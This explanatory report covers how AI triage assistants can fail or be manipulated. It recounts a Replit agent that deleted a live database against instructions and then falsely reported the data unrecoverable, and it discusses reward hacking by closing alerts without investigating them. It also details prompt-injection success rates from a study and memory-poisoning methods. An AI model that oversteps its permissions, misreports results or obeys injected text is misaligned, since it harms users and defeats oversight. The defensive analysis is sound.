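| The attackers | They wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and took 50 terabytes of data |

Krebs on Security's *Iran-Backed Hackers Claim Wiper Attack on Medtech Firm Stryker* (2026), an early report, cites an unnamed source who said the intruders appeared to have used Intune's own remote wipe command. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* adds details from a source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. According to that source, the intruders took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator account, which has the widest powers in Microsoft's cloud, and then sent the wipes.

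The figure of 200,000 comes from Handala, a group that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry. That would be about 3.6 devices per employee, compared with 1.4 for the press figure. The press figure is more plausible, although Handala's also includes servers. TechRadar reports that investigators found no sign that the group had stolen data, which is another reason to doubt its claims.

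The wipes took place from 5:00 to 8:00 a.m. UTC, according to Fixed Intel's repost of BleepingComputer's story. The intruders erased almost 80,000 devices in those three hours, or more than 400 a minute. Intune's limit of 100 devices per bulk command would have slowed them very little, because they would have needed only 800 commands, or one every 13 seconds or so. They may not have used the console's bulk command at all, since Microsoft also lets a program send wipes.

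Stryker first stated that it had found no malware, but corrected this in the 23 March entry of its *Customer Updates* (2026). Investigators had found a malicious file that the intruders used to run commands and hide their activity, though it could not spread. An antivirus scan of the laptops would still not have stopped the wipes, because each device was carrying out a valid command from its management system.

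The wipes also seem to have removed tools that staff needed for the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* relays posts by people who claimed to work at Stryker, some of whom said the wipes also hit their personal phones and removed the second sign-in factor they needed to reach their accounts. The company reportedly told staff to remove Intune from their personal devices. Removing Intune would protect a phone from further wipes but also stop the company from managing it. In Ireland, where Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers, staff turned to WhatsApp for updates, according to press reports that Krebs on Security cites.

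Stryker said its medical products remained safe to use, but the disruption still affected patients. Hospitals rescheduled some operations planned for the week of 16 March because personalised implants were late. Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In a regulatory filing of 9 April, Stryker (2026) reported that it was fully operational again and expected no material effect on its full-year forecast. The attack did affect first-quarter results, which fell short of analysts' expectations, according to *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* (Newmarker, 2026).

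### When security software disables healthy machines

The largest failure of this kind was caused by a faulty update, not an intruder. CrowdStrike sent the update on 19 July 2024 to Windows machines running its EDR software. It was a data file that told the software what attacks to look for. The file relied on 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read one that did not exist. Part of EDR software runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

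CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet downloaded it but did little for those that had. Many of those machines crashed on every restart, before they could download the correction. Technicians often had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key.

An automated response that pushes a script or policy could fail in the same way as the faulty file, although that file was not a response to an alert. A mistake in the script or policy can reach every device before anyone notices the first failures, and the broken devices may be unable to receive the repair. CrowdStrike had not been releasing files like the faulty one in stages, and it promised to do so afterwards. Staged release limits a bad change to the first small group of devices, if somebody checks them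 before the release continues.

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that produced a false positive, mistaking svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run, for a virus. On many Windows XP machines, the antivirus software automatically quarantined or deleted the file. The machines then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Quarantine is normally easy to reverse, but administrators could not simply send a repair over the network and had to visit the affected machines.

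### An AI agent deletes a live database

AI agents have also destroyed data without an attacker's involvement. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported on the social network X that an AI coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier state.

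Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. The agent still had technical permission to delete the data despite Lemkin's instruction, whereas an agent working in a separate test database cannot reach live data. Similarly, for an assistant that handles alerts, an instruction not to wipe devices is much weaker protection than an account without permission to wipe them.

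The agent's false report could have done as much harm as the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed. After a harmful response, a SOC should check the devices and backups itself rather than rely on the assistant's account of what can be recovered.

### Choosing a response for the finance laptop

The damage in these cases depended on how many devices one action reached, how quickly it spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it disabled the tools needed for recovery. The same four factors help in choosing a response for FIN-LT-042.

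Collecting more data scores well on all of them, and it could also reveal network connections that the earlier search missed. That search returned nothing, perhaps because the laptop's records had never reached the SIEM. Microsoft's investigation package comes from the laptop itself and includes its active connections and the domain names it recently looked up. The assistant should request the package immediately but should not delay isolation for long to wait for it.

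Isolation affects one laptop and is usually easy to reverse. Before isolating the laptop, the assistant should check whether it relies on a web proxy or sends all its traffic through a VPN, since either could make it hard to reconnect. The assistant should also know how to reach j.marsh by phone, because email and chat may stop working.

Besides affecting the laptop, disabling j.marsh's account would block email on the phone and access to the accounting system. It could stop an intruder who has stolen the password from logging in elsewhere, but any malicious program on the laptop would keep running. The SOC may need both actions if the investigation finds evidence of a stolen password, but it has found none so far.

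Quarantining the Word document on this one laptop would be a small step. Blocking the file across the organisation could protect other recipients of the email, but if the document turned out to be a legitimate template, nobody in the finance department could use it.

Wiping the laptop at this stage would add little protection, because isolation already cuts off an intruder's connection to it. A wipe would also destroy the document, the traces of what the macro did and any payroll files that nobody had backed up, and an intruder could still use a stolen password. If the investigation confirms an attack, the IT department can still wipe the laptop after saving the evidence.

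The greater risk comes from applying a rule that works for one laptop to many laptops at once. Suppose the IT department releases a new finance template with a macro that runs whoami, and 60 employees open it on the same morning. Each laptop raises an alert in which Word started the chain of programs, and each alert on its own seems to have a 17% chance of being an attack. But all 60 alerts have the same harmless cause, so an assistant that isolates every such laptop would be wrong each time and would cut off the whole department, at a cost of 120,000 by the earlier figures.

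Sixty similar alerts could equally mean that a malicious document is spreading, which is when fast isolation is most valuable. The assistant can look for a common cause before it acts, for example by checking whether all 60 laptops opened the same file and who created it. The SOC can also limit the assistant to five isolations an hour and have it call a person when it reaches the limit. This reduces the first-hour cost of a mistake over a harmless template from 120,000 to about 10,000, but if the document is malicious, the other 55 laptops stay connected until the person answers.

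## Can the assistant be misled or exceed its authority?

The finance template that runs whoami would mislead the assistant by accident. An attacker can also mislead it deliberately, because the attacker wrote much of the text the assistant has to read.

### Text that the attacker wrote

On the finance laptop, outsiders could have chosen the wording of most of the useful evidence.

| What the assistant reads | Who can choose the wording |
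|---|---|
| Time, device name, rule name | The organisation and its software |
| Command line | Whoever wrote the macro |
| Name and contents of the Word document | Whoever wrote the document |
| Subject and body of the email | The sender |
| Change tickets | Employees, or anyone using an employee's account |

A language model receives this material and its own instructions as one stream of text. Prompt injection is text in the material that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) explains that natural language mixes instructions with data, so a model has difficulty telling safe operations from instructions somebody has slipped in. Databases have a similar problem, which is why the sales of drop tables set off an alert. Programmers can solve it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text as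 a command. Language models do not yet separate the two as strictly.

The most obvious effect of injected text is that the assistant wrongly dismisses an alert. It may also escalate the alert but understate the threat, so that analysts respond slowly. If the assistant can act on devices and accounts, injected text could lead it to disconnect a healthy server or lock out an innocent employee. A misleading email can fool a human analyst too, but text that fools an assistant may work again on every alert the assistant reads, and at every organisation that uses the same product.

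### How often injection works

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured this with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, as the analyst. They assumed an attacker who has no password or access to the internal network and can only send traffic to the organisation's public servers. The servers log that traffic, including the web addresses requested and the user names tried.

The researchers generated 200 log entries for each test condition, 120 of them attacks, and added misleading text to one field of every attack entry. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers counted an injection as successful if the model labelled the attack harmless, omitted it or played it down in the summary, or advised doing nothing.

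The tests used four kinds of text. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label, and text disguised as encoded data had no effect on any task. With no defence in place, false claims of authority led the model to label 68% of the attacks harmless. Text that imitated the formatting of trusted output spoiled 96% of the summaries. Those summaries rarely called an attack harmless outright, so a check for an explicit "benign" label would have missed nearly all of them.

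The table shows how often injection succeeded under each defence. The last three columns give the result for whichever kind of text worked best.

| Defence | Average, all texts and tasks | Labels, best text | Summaries, best text | Recommendations, best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking log text as data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
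| Marking, plus a fixed output format | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages are low partly because they include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. A real attacker would try to use text that works, so the last three columns are a better guide. In those columns, the filter and the fixed format did about equally well, given a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points on most figures. The researchers did not test the two together. They also reported results only for the attack entries, so we don't know whether the defences caused more false alarms.

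These percentages probably don't carry over to current products, because GPT-4o-mini is old, the logs were synthetic, and the model could neither search for evidence nor act. Newer models may resist injection better, but Pandey and Bhujang expect assistants with tools to be more exposed. Their simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that plain orders would make the undefended model label 92% of attacks harmless. The real figure was zero, so a SOC has to test its own model, as it does for calibration.

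### What each defence can do

Marking retrieved text as data means labeling each log field and telling the model that nothing inside it is an instruction. This takes little effort, and it cut the success rate of false authority claims on labels from 68% to 15%. But the marking is only another instruction, which the model may fail to follow. A filter that removes suspicious phrases catches only those its author expected, and it can also remove evidence. Analysts should still be able to see the original text, because an attempt to instruct the assistant is a strong sign that the alert deserves attention.

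A fixed output format limits what the model can write. The two Elastic agents that give verdicts must state them in a fixed form on the first line, and the workflow acts on that line. Injected text therefore cannot make either agent send the workflow a new command, but it can still make an agent choose the wrong verdict, since "false positive, high confidence" is a valid line. Pandey and Bhujang suggest also requiring the model to cite the fields that support a harmless verdict. For a recommendation to do nothing, they want explicit evidence that a program can check.

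Fixed queries are safer than a model because they compare a file name with other values and never follow it as an instruction. Elastic runs its queries first, so many alerts never reach a model. The remaining alerts are ambiguous, and the model has to read text the attacker may have written to judge them. Elastic advises passing the model only selected fields, mainly to save money, and this also limits how much of that text the model reads. But the selected fields include the command line, and an assistant could hardly judge the finance laptop case without it.

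The SOC could also use a fixed query to send a person every alert in which Word started the chain of programs, whatever the model's verdict. On the earlier invented figures, that would be 238 of every 10,000 alerts from the PowerShell rule. The query uses the EDR software's record of which program started which, so text inside the document cannot change the result.

The last defence is to separate the component that reads from the one that acts. A model reads the email and the document but has no control over devices. It passes a few fixed values, such as the device name and a recommended action, to a program that checks them against the EDR records before acting. The attacker's text never reaches the program. This separation weakens if the model passes on free text. For example, Elastic's final review agent reads the other agents' comments, which could repeat an injected sentence. Elastic's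 account includes no injection test.

Even a strict separation protects against wrongful actions better than against wrongful dismissals. If the reader recommends dismissing an alert and the program has no rule against it, the program closes the alert.

### How a mistake spreads through memory

Many assistants store analysts' feedback and use it on later alerts. Elastic's workflow, for example, flags matching cases that were marked as false positives for the same alert. This saves a lot of work when the analysts were right, but it can also repeat their mistakes. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes the alert from FIN-LT-042 with the note "finance macro, expected". When a second finance laptop raises the same alert, the assistant finds the note and dismisses the second alert too.

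Memory shared across alerts links mistakes that would otherwise be independent. Suppose an intruder sets off an alert on each of three laptops, and the assistant has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing each one. If the three decisions are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the assistant copies its first verdict to the other two, the chance is 1 in 10. The false-negative rate is 10% in both cases, so a test that reports only this rate, or that starts each alert with an empty memory, would not reveal the difference.

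The mistake can also create false evidence that it was correct. After the assistant has closed 20 alerts because of the note, the SOC's records show 20 more false positives from the rule, which makes the rule's next alert look even less likely to be an attack.

A mistaken note does less damage if it is narrow. It could apply only to one file, identified by its digital fingerprint, and expire after a month. It should also name the analyst who wrote it and the evidence behind it. If the assistant records which alerts each note influenced, the SOC can reopen them when somebody finds the mistake.

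Attackers could try to write to the assistant's memory. Microsoft found attempts by 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries, to plant promotional entries in AI assistants' memory. The results varied between assistants and over time. These companies wanted the assistants to recommend them, but an intruder could use the same method, and a planted entry would outlast the email or log that carried it. Only analysts should therefore be able to add notes to a triage assistant's memory.

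### Exceeding the task without an attack

An assistant can also go beyond its task even when nobody has tampered with it. If an administrator tells it to stop the flood of PowerShell alerts from the finance department, it could investigate their cause, as the administrator intended, or switch off the detection rule, which would also stop the alerts.

More serious failures emerged in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

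Microsoft now advises customers to plan for such behaviour. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026), who heads identity and network access at Microsoft, compares AI agents to insiders, people who already have access to an organisation's systems. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, he argues that a model should not be "its own security authority" and that its controls must sit where it cannot bypass them.

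BusinessToday's *'AI models cannot be trusted'* quotes a post by Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft's security business, saying that frontier models, "regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". She argues that developers train models to achieve results, which often leads to reward hacking (meeting the measure of success without doing what it was meant to measure), and that models are not optimised for an organisation's norms. She does not claim that the models are malicious. If a SOC judges a triage assistant by the number of open alerts, the assistant could improve its score by closing alerts without investigating them.

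Microsoft sells the controls it recommends, so it benefits if customers accept this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on its products. Replit's AI agent deleted a live database despite being told not to change anything, because its permissions allowed the deletion.

Microsoft's products also include Guardian Agents, AI agents that monitor other agents. People set the policies and approval conditions, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026). The Guardian Agents investigate why an agent's risk has changed and recommend or apply restrictions. Microsoft reasons that staff cannot check every warning in a company that runs thousands of agents. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* raises the question of who will supervise these supervising agents. The same injected text could mislead both a Guardian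 Agent built on a language model and the agent it supervises, so a Guardian Agent can add to fixed limits but should not replace them.

### Limits outside the model

Five limits work even if the model has reached a completely wrong conclusion.

The assistant needs its own identity. If it works through an analyst's account, no one can tell from the logs whether the assistant or the analyst isolated a laptop, and blocking the assistant also blocks the analyst. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities separate from their users', according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports that Microsoft's controls can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee. Each agent should also have an owner who is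 accountable for it. Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's security chief, recommended this in 2025, according to IDM's *Microsoft Security Chief Warns of AI 'Double Agent'*.

That identity should carry only the permissions its task needs. Triage requires permission to read alerts and logs, open a case and perhaps isolate a laptop, but not to wipe devices, push scripts or edit detection rules. Ready-made roles can grant too much access. Intune's Help Desk Operator role, for example, would be a poor choice because it includes permission to wipe devices. Microsoft's system also prevents an agent from obtaining authority that its user lacks, but this limit is weak if the user is a senior administrator.

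Help Net Security notes that narrow permissions do not remove the risk, because an agent can encounter a malicious instruction while using its authorized access. Mynavi News describes an expenses agent that reads such an instruction in an outside document and attempts something unrelated to expenses. Microsoft's software could respond by limiting the agent to reading data, requiring a person's approval, or stopping the agent.

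Temporary credentials limit how long an error or theft can cause harm. A credential is whatever proves the assistant's identity to another system, such as a digital token. JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos* reports that Microsoft's new system grants agents privileges for a specific task and a limited time. For example, the assistant might get 15 minutes' permission to isolate FIN-LT-042 and no other device. A time limit alone is not enough, because at the speed reported for the Stryker wipes, 15 minutes would be long enough to erase more than 6,000 devices.

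The SOC therefore also needs to cap the number of devices the assistant can affect. A separate program should do the counting, because a model can lose count or be manipulated into ignoring the limit. The program should count devices rather than commands, since a single command can reach 100 devices in Intune's console. The program also needs a list of machines the assistant must never act on, because isolating one server can cut off every virtual machine on it. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) mentions least-privilege access, approval controls and audit logging in Microsoft Perception, the security system that includes Microsoft's alert-triage agents. None of these controls caps the number of devices affected, so a buyer should also ask about a device cap.

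Finally, somebody must be able to stop the assistant at once. The stop control should revoke its credentials rather than send it a message asking it to stop. It should also cancel pending commands, such as an order to isolate an offline laptop, which could otherwise take effect days after the SOC has shut the assistant down.

### Which limits would protect the finance laptop

The table applies these limits to five wrong decisions that could follow from the alert on FIN-LT-042.

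| Wrong decision | What contains it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop over a legitimate macro | Nothing prevents it, but an administrator can usually release the laptop | An afternoon's lost work |
| Wipe the laptop | No permission to wipe | The alert still needs an investigation |
| Isolate all 60 finance laptops over one template | A cap of five an hour | Five laptops cut off before a person looks |
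| Switch off the PowerShell rule | No permission to edit rules | The alerts keep arriving |
| Dismiss the alert although an intruder is on the laptop | None of the five limits | The intruder continues |

A separate identity for the assistant doesn't prevent any of these decisions, but it shows afterwards which ones the assistant made. Temporary credentials that allowed it to act only on FIN-LT-042 would stop it from isolating the other 59 laptops.

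The last row is the hardest to deal with. Closing an alert affects no device and looks like ordinary work, so limits on what the assistant can do to devices don't prevent it. The SOC can make closing alerts a separate permission and withhold it for some alerts, including those in which Word started the chain of programs. The assistant could then recommend dismissing those alerts but not close them itself. A cap can also help, with the program holding the rest for a person if the assistant closes more than a set number of alerts from one rule in an hour. That would catch a bad note in the memory that affects dozens of laptops, but it would miss an isolated wrong dismissal.

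## Which decisions should wait for a person?

The assistant's permissions limit what it can do. Within those limits, the SOC has to decide which actions the assistant may take by itself and which need a person's approval first.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the assistant does | What the person does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | Decides and carries it out | Nothing happens |
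| Action after approval | Prepares the action and runs it once a named person consents | Consents or refuses | Nothing happens |
| Action that a person can stop or reverse | Runs the action at once and tells someone | Leaves it, stops it or undoes it | The action stands, unless it has a time limit |
| Action alone | Runs the action and records it in a log | Nothing, unless someone reads the log | The action stands |

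A person makes the decision whether the assistant only advises or acts after approval, but the two arrangements need different safeguards. An assistant that only advises needs no control over devices. One that acts after approval does, so a separate program has to check that somebody has approved the action. If the model does the checking, it could act on an approval that nobody gave.

A person can reverse an action only after learning of it. If the assistant isolates a device and the notice goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, the assistant is in effect acting alone from Friday evening to Monday morning.

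### A separate decision for each action

The SOC should set the assistant's authority separately for each action, according to whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, how much harm a delay would do, and how likely an attack must be to justify it. Vendors often describe a whole product as autonomous or as keeping people in control, but a single setting for every action would either make analysts approve each copy of a log or let the assistant erase a laptop on a guess.

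The table does this for the finance laptop and a critical server. The percentages come from the invented costs used earlier.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Harm from waiting | Chance of an attack that justifies it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | Nothing to undo | One laptop | Evidence may disappear | Almost any | Acts alone |
| Isolate the laptop | Usually, from the console | One laptop | High within minutes | Above 2% | Acts, and a person can reverse it |
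| Isolate a critical server | Yes, but not the lost business | Everyone who uses it | High within minutes | Above 50% | Waits for approval |
| Disable j.marsh's account | Yes | One person, on every device | High if an intruder has the password | Depends on signs of a stolen password | Waits for approval |
| Wipe the laptop | No | One laptop | Low after isolation | A confirmed attack | Waits for a second administrator |
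| Close the alert | Yes, if anyone looks at it again | One alert, or a whole intrusion | A longer queue | Below 0.05% | Advises |

At an estimated 17%, the assistant can isolate FIN-LT-042 immediately and phone an analyst, who can release the device. If the same isolation were the sixth within an hour, it would exceed the cap suggested earlier, so the assistant would have to wait for approval.

A wipe should wait for a person's approval even if the assistant is 99% sure of an attack. Isolating the device would already have removed most of the urgency, so waiting an hour for a second opinion would do little harm. A stolen laptop is a harder case, because a wipe may be the only way to protect its data. But the wipe command cannot reach the laptop until it connects to the internet, so an administrator on call will often have time to approve the wipe.

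### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent divides the work differently. It runs inside Microsoft Defender, the company's console for security alerts. Microsoft documents the following steps:

1. A supported alert appears, and the agent starts automatically.
2. The agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident, so that analysts can filter the queue for its work.
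3. It examines the evidence and classifies the alert as a true or false positive.
4. If it chooses false positive, it closes the alert. If it chooses true positive, it leaves the incident open for an analyst to investigate.
5. In both cases it records an explanation in ordinary language and a diagram of the steps it took.

Microsoft documents only these two verdicts, so it is unclear how the agent would handle an alert like the one on the finance laptop, where an attack is plausible but only a person can rule out the innocent explanations.

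For each step, the diagram shows a title, a completion status, a duration and a time, but no detailed account of what the agent did. Microsoft advises users to infer the purpose of a step from its title. An analyst could therefore see that the agent had run a search but could not tell from the diagram whether the search was a good one.

For cloud and identity alerts, the agent needs permission to read basic security data and manage alerts. For emails that users report, it also needs permission to read the messages. The required permissions do not include isolating or wiping a device. During setup, an administrator either creates a new identity for the agent, which Microsoft recommends, or connects an existing user account. Microsoft tells customers to give the people who monitor the agent at least the permissions the agent has. Only a Security Administrator can set up, pause or remove the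 agent.

Analysts can correct a verdict and explain why. The agent learns from the explanation only if the analyst selects an option to teach it; otherwise, Microsoft keeps the comment for audit. Before saving a lesson, the analyst can preview how the agent has interpreted it, and the software checks it for relevance and for conflicts with earlier feedback. According to the May 2026 documentation, this works only for email and collaboration alerts, and only once per alert.

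These rules help keep accidental lessons out of the agent's memory, but they do not require a second person. An analyst whose permissions match the agent's can teach it a lesson, while only a Security Administrator can reject one. In Microsoft's example of feedback, an analyst tells the agent not to flag emails from a training supplier unless the linked page contains malware. An attacker who took over the supplier's mailbox could link to a fake login page that steals passwords but contains no malware.

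### The agent's unsupervised act is dismissal

The agent leaves apparent attacks to people but closes apparent false positives by itself. Microsoft says that in most organisations, more than 90% of the emails users report as suspicious are false positives. Suppose users report 1,000 emails, 100 of which are attacks, and the agent wrongly dismisses 5 of those attacks. Analysts would see the other 95, but the 5 would be among 905 closed alerts that nobody has a reason to open.

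Removing a malicious email from people's mailboxes, by contrast, waits for an analyst's approval. The two risks suggest the opposite arrangement, because nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, whereas the owner of a wrongly deleted email may ask for it and an administrator can usually restore it.

There is still a good argument for Microsoft's design. If analysts had to confirm every dismissal, the agent would save them much less work. Defender also has a built-in rule that closes every alert of this type. Customers have to switch it off because the agent skips closed alerts, and *Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR* (Graewer, 2026) warns that the agent otherwise has nothing to triage. In a SOC that used the rule, the agent now examines alerts that nobody was triaging.

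A SOC should still measure what the agent misses. Microsoft says the agent's performance page shows daily activity, average time to triage and computing use, but none of these would reveal an alert that the agent wrongly dismissed.

### Which alerts the agent covers

Microsoft's documentation from May 2026 lists one type of email alert, more than 50 cloud alerts and three identity alerts, including one for password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts). Only the email part had left preview. Two of the cloud alerts concern encoded commands, as the alert on the finance laptop did, but none of the listed alerts come from EDR software on a laptop or phone.

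Coverage has since grown. Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that its Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. That probably includes device alerts, which Defender queues normally contain, but it doesn't show whether the agent covers the encoded-PowerShell rule. The figure also measures how many alerts the agent can process, not how many it classifies correctly. Administrators can see the supported alert types in the agent's settings and switch each one on or off.

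### What Microsoft Perception can do, and when it asks

The November announcement was part of the general release of Microsoft Perception, which coordinates several security agents. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that four defensive agents and the Recon Agent are generally available. Business Standard (2026) names these agents and a sixth that has also left preview.

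| Agent or function | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alert Triage Agent | Assesses incoming alerts | Available |
| Attack Investigation Agent | Reconstructs an attack and recommends a response | Available |
| Detection Authoring Agent | Helps write detection rules | Available |
| Threat Intelligence Agent | Applies information about known threats | Available |
| Recon Agent | Finds and confirms weaknesses | Available |
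| Posture Prioritisation Agent | Ranks weaknesses to fix | Available |
| Risk Reduction Agent | Helps reduce the risk from those weaknesses | Preview |
| Web App Pen Test Agent | Tests web applications for weaknesses | Preview |
| Vulnerability shielding | Temporarily protects software that lacks an update | Preview |

Customers can have the triage and investigation agents start automatically when an incident meets set conditions. The investigation agent may then recommend containing an account or isolating a device. For the finance laptop, a recommendation to isolate could be ready before an analyst opens the alert.

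Microsoft says Perception asks for approval before "critical" or "high-impact" actions, but its product page defines neither term. Business Standard reports that customers decide which actions need approval, and also that teams must approve high-impact ones. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* also says customers will have to decide which actions need approval. If a customer doesn't specify these actions in advance, it might not learn until an incident whether Perception treats isolating a server as high-impact.

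United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) reports that, according to the documentation, users can read an agent's reasoning, approve or reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the session. These controls look sensible, but the paper calls them unproven because Microsoft had published no record of how they perform when an agent is wrong or has been manipulated. It advises customers to test approvals during realistic incidents and to find out how they would reverse a bad change. The assessment dates from August, when the preview was days old, so customers may have learned more since.

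Microsoft seems to have been cautious at first. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* notes that the company left autonomous remediation out of the initial preview.

### When a second administrator has to agree

Intune has its own approval system, called Multi Admin Approval, which applies to human administrators as well. For wipes, it works roughly as follows:

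1. An administrator creates an access policy that covers wipes and names a group of approvers. A second administrator has to approve the policy itself.
2. When someone later orders a wipe, Intune holds the command and asks for a written justification.
3. A member of the approver group reads the request. The person who made the request cannot approve it, even if that person belongs to the group.
4. If the approver consents, the wipe can go ahead. If the approver refuses, the device keeps its data.

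After the wipes at Stryker in March 2026, CISA urged American organisations to use this kind of control. Its advice, quoted in Help Net Security's *Secure endpoint management systems immediately, CISA urges*, covers wipes as well as changes to applications, scripts, configurations and administrators' roles. Protecting only the wipe command would leave other ways to destroy the same data, such as running a script that deletes files.

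CISA asks for approval from a second administrative account, which may not belong to a second person. An administrator with two accounts could approve their own request, and so could an intruder who had stolen both. An intruder with a Global Administrator account, like the one intruders reportedly created at Stryker, might be able to add another account to the approver group and use it to approve device wipes. CISA therefore also recommends narrow administrative roles and phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

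Multi Admin Approval also does not cover isolating a device through the EDR product or dismissing an alert. It can't prevent a mistake that both administrators make, such as approving a wipe for the wrong group of laptops. An organisation that connects an assistant to Intune should test whether the policy still holds a wipe for approval when a program sends it, because an assistant would probably send its commands that way.

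Microsoft now also offers AI help with approvals. An agent in Intune reviews requests and recommends approving them, rejecting them, or examining them more closely if it could not fully assess the risk. An administrator then opens the request and approves or rejects it. In one example from Microsoft, the agent recommends rejecting a script.

### Is approval too slow?

The main argument for letting software respond by itself is that it can act faster than people. David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice-president for AI security, said, "We believe fundamentally you need agents to fight agents" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*, 2026). Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can respond at machine speed.

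Microsoft's best example is a type of phishing campaign run with EvilTokens, a kit sold as a service to criminals. A year ago, such a campaign took about 14 days. More recently, Microsoft saw comparable activity grow from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. If the number grew exponentially, it doubled about every 10 minutes and would have grown more than sevenfold during a half-hour wait for approval.

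Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it charges for Perception by usage, so it earns more when customers give the agents more work. The EvilTokens figures also come from Microsoft and compare only two points, which may not be typical.

Other organisations prefer to leave containment to people, as ManageEngine does with its assistant and Target's security staff did with their detection tool. This caution can also protect the vendor, which is less likely to be blamed if a customer's analyst disconnects a hospital's server by mistake.

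The two sides are often talking about different actions. The need for speed is a strong reason to isolate a single laptop without waiting for a person, since few SOCs can promise a decision within the roughly three minutes estimated earlier. It is a weak reason to wipe a laptop without approval, because the wipe can wait once the laptop is isolated. It is no reason to close alerts without review, because alerts need to be reviewed sooner when intruders move quickly.

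The case for having a person decide is strongest when an action affects many people or causes irreversible losses. For isolating a single laptop, the main argument is that about five of every six isolations would interrupt someone who had done nothing unusual. Employees may not accept these interruptions, even if the attacks stopped justify them. If a manager then switched off automatic isolation altogether, the SOC would lose the benefit of stopping attacks this way.

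Microsoft's products ask for human approval for some actions but not others. Perception asks for approval before high-impact actions, while Microsoft promotes Defender's automatic containment of high-confidence threats as working without "waiting for human approval". Vulnerability shielding, which Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes as on by default, also applies protections autonomously during an active attack. These protections are temporary, and Microsoft says the software applies the narrowest one that works.

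### Actions that expire unless a person renews them

Isolating a server immediately for a limited time can be worthwhile even when a full isolation would cost too much. Suppose isolating a critical server for a four-hour afternoon costs 50,000, spread evenly over that time, and a reviewer who is always right needs 15 minutes to check the alert. The chance of an attack is still 17%, the avoidable loss is 100,000, and an intruder takes 29 minutes on average to move to another machine.

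| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Isolate the server for the whole afternoon | 50,000 |
| Do nothing | 17,000 |
| Review for 15 minutes, then isolate the server if there is an attack | 15,400 |
| Isolate the server for 15 minutes during the review, and renew only if there is an attack | 11,100 |

Reviewing first costs more than the short isolation because about 40% of intruders would have moved beyond the device within the 15 minutes. The short isolation remains less expensive as long as the interruption costs less than about 8,300. Interrupting a server that takes payments, or one that doctors use during operations, could cost far more, so a person should approve the isolation first.

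The SOC also has to choose what happens if nobody answers. When the isolation expires, the server reconnects, and an intruder's program may still be running on it. The assistant should therefore call a second person several minutes before the isolation expires.

Automatic expiry would probably be a mistake for the finance laptop. If an afternoon's isolation costs 2,000, each hour costs about 500, while reconnecting a laptop that nobody has examined carries an expected loss of up to 17,000. The isolation should last until a person ends it, with reminders so that nobody forgets j.marsh. Expiry is more useful where each extra minute of the action is expensive.

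### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act probably does not require human oversight of an ordinary triage assistant. The oversight duty in Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as such. A recital guides how courts read the law but does not itself create a rule.

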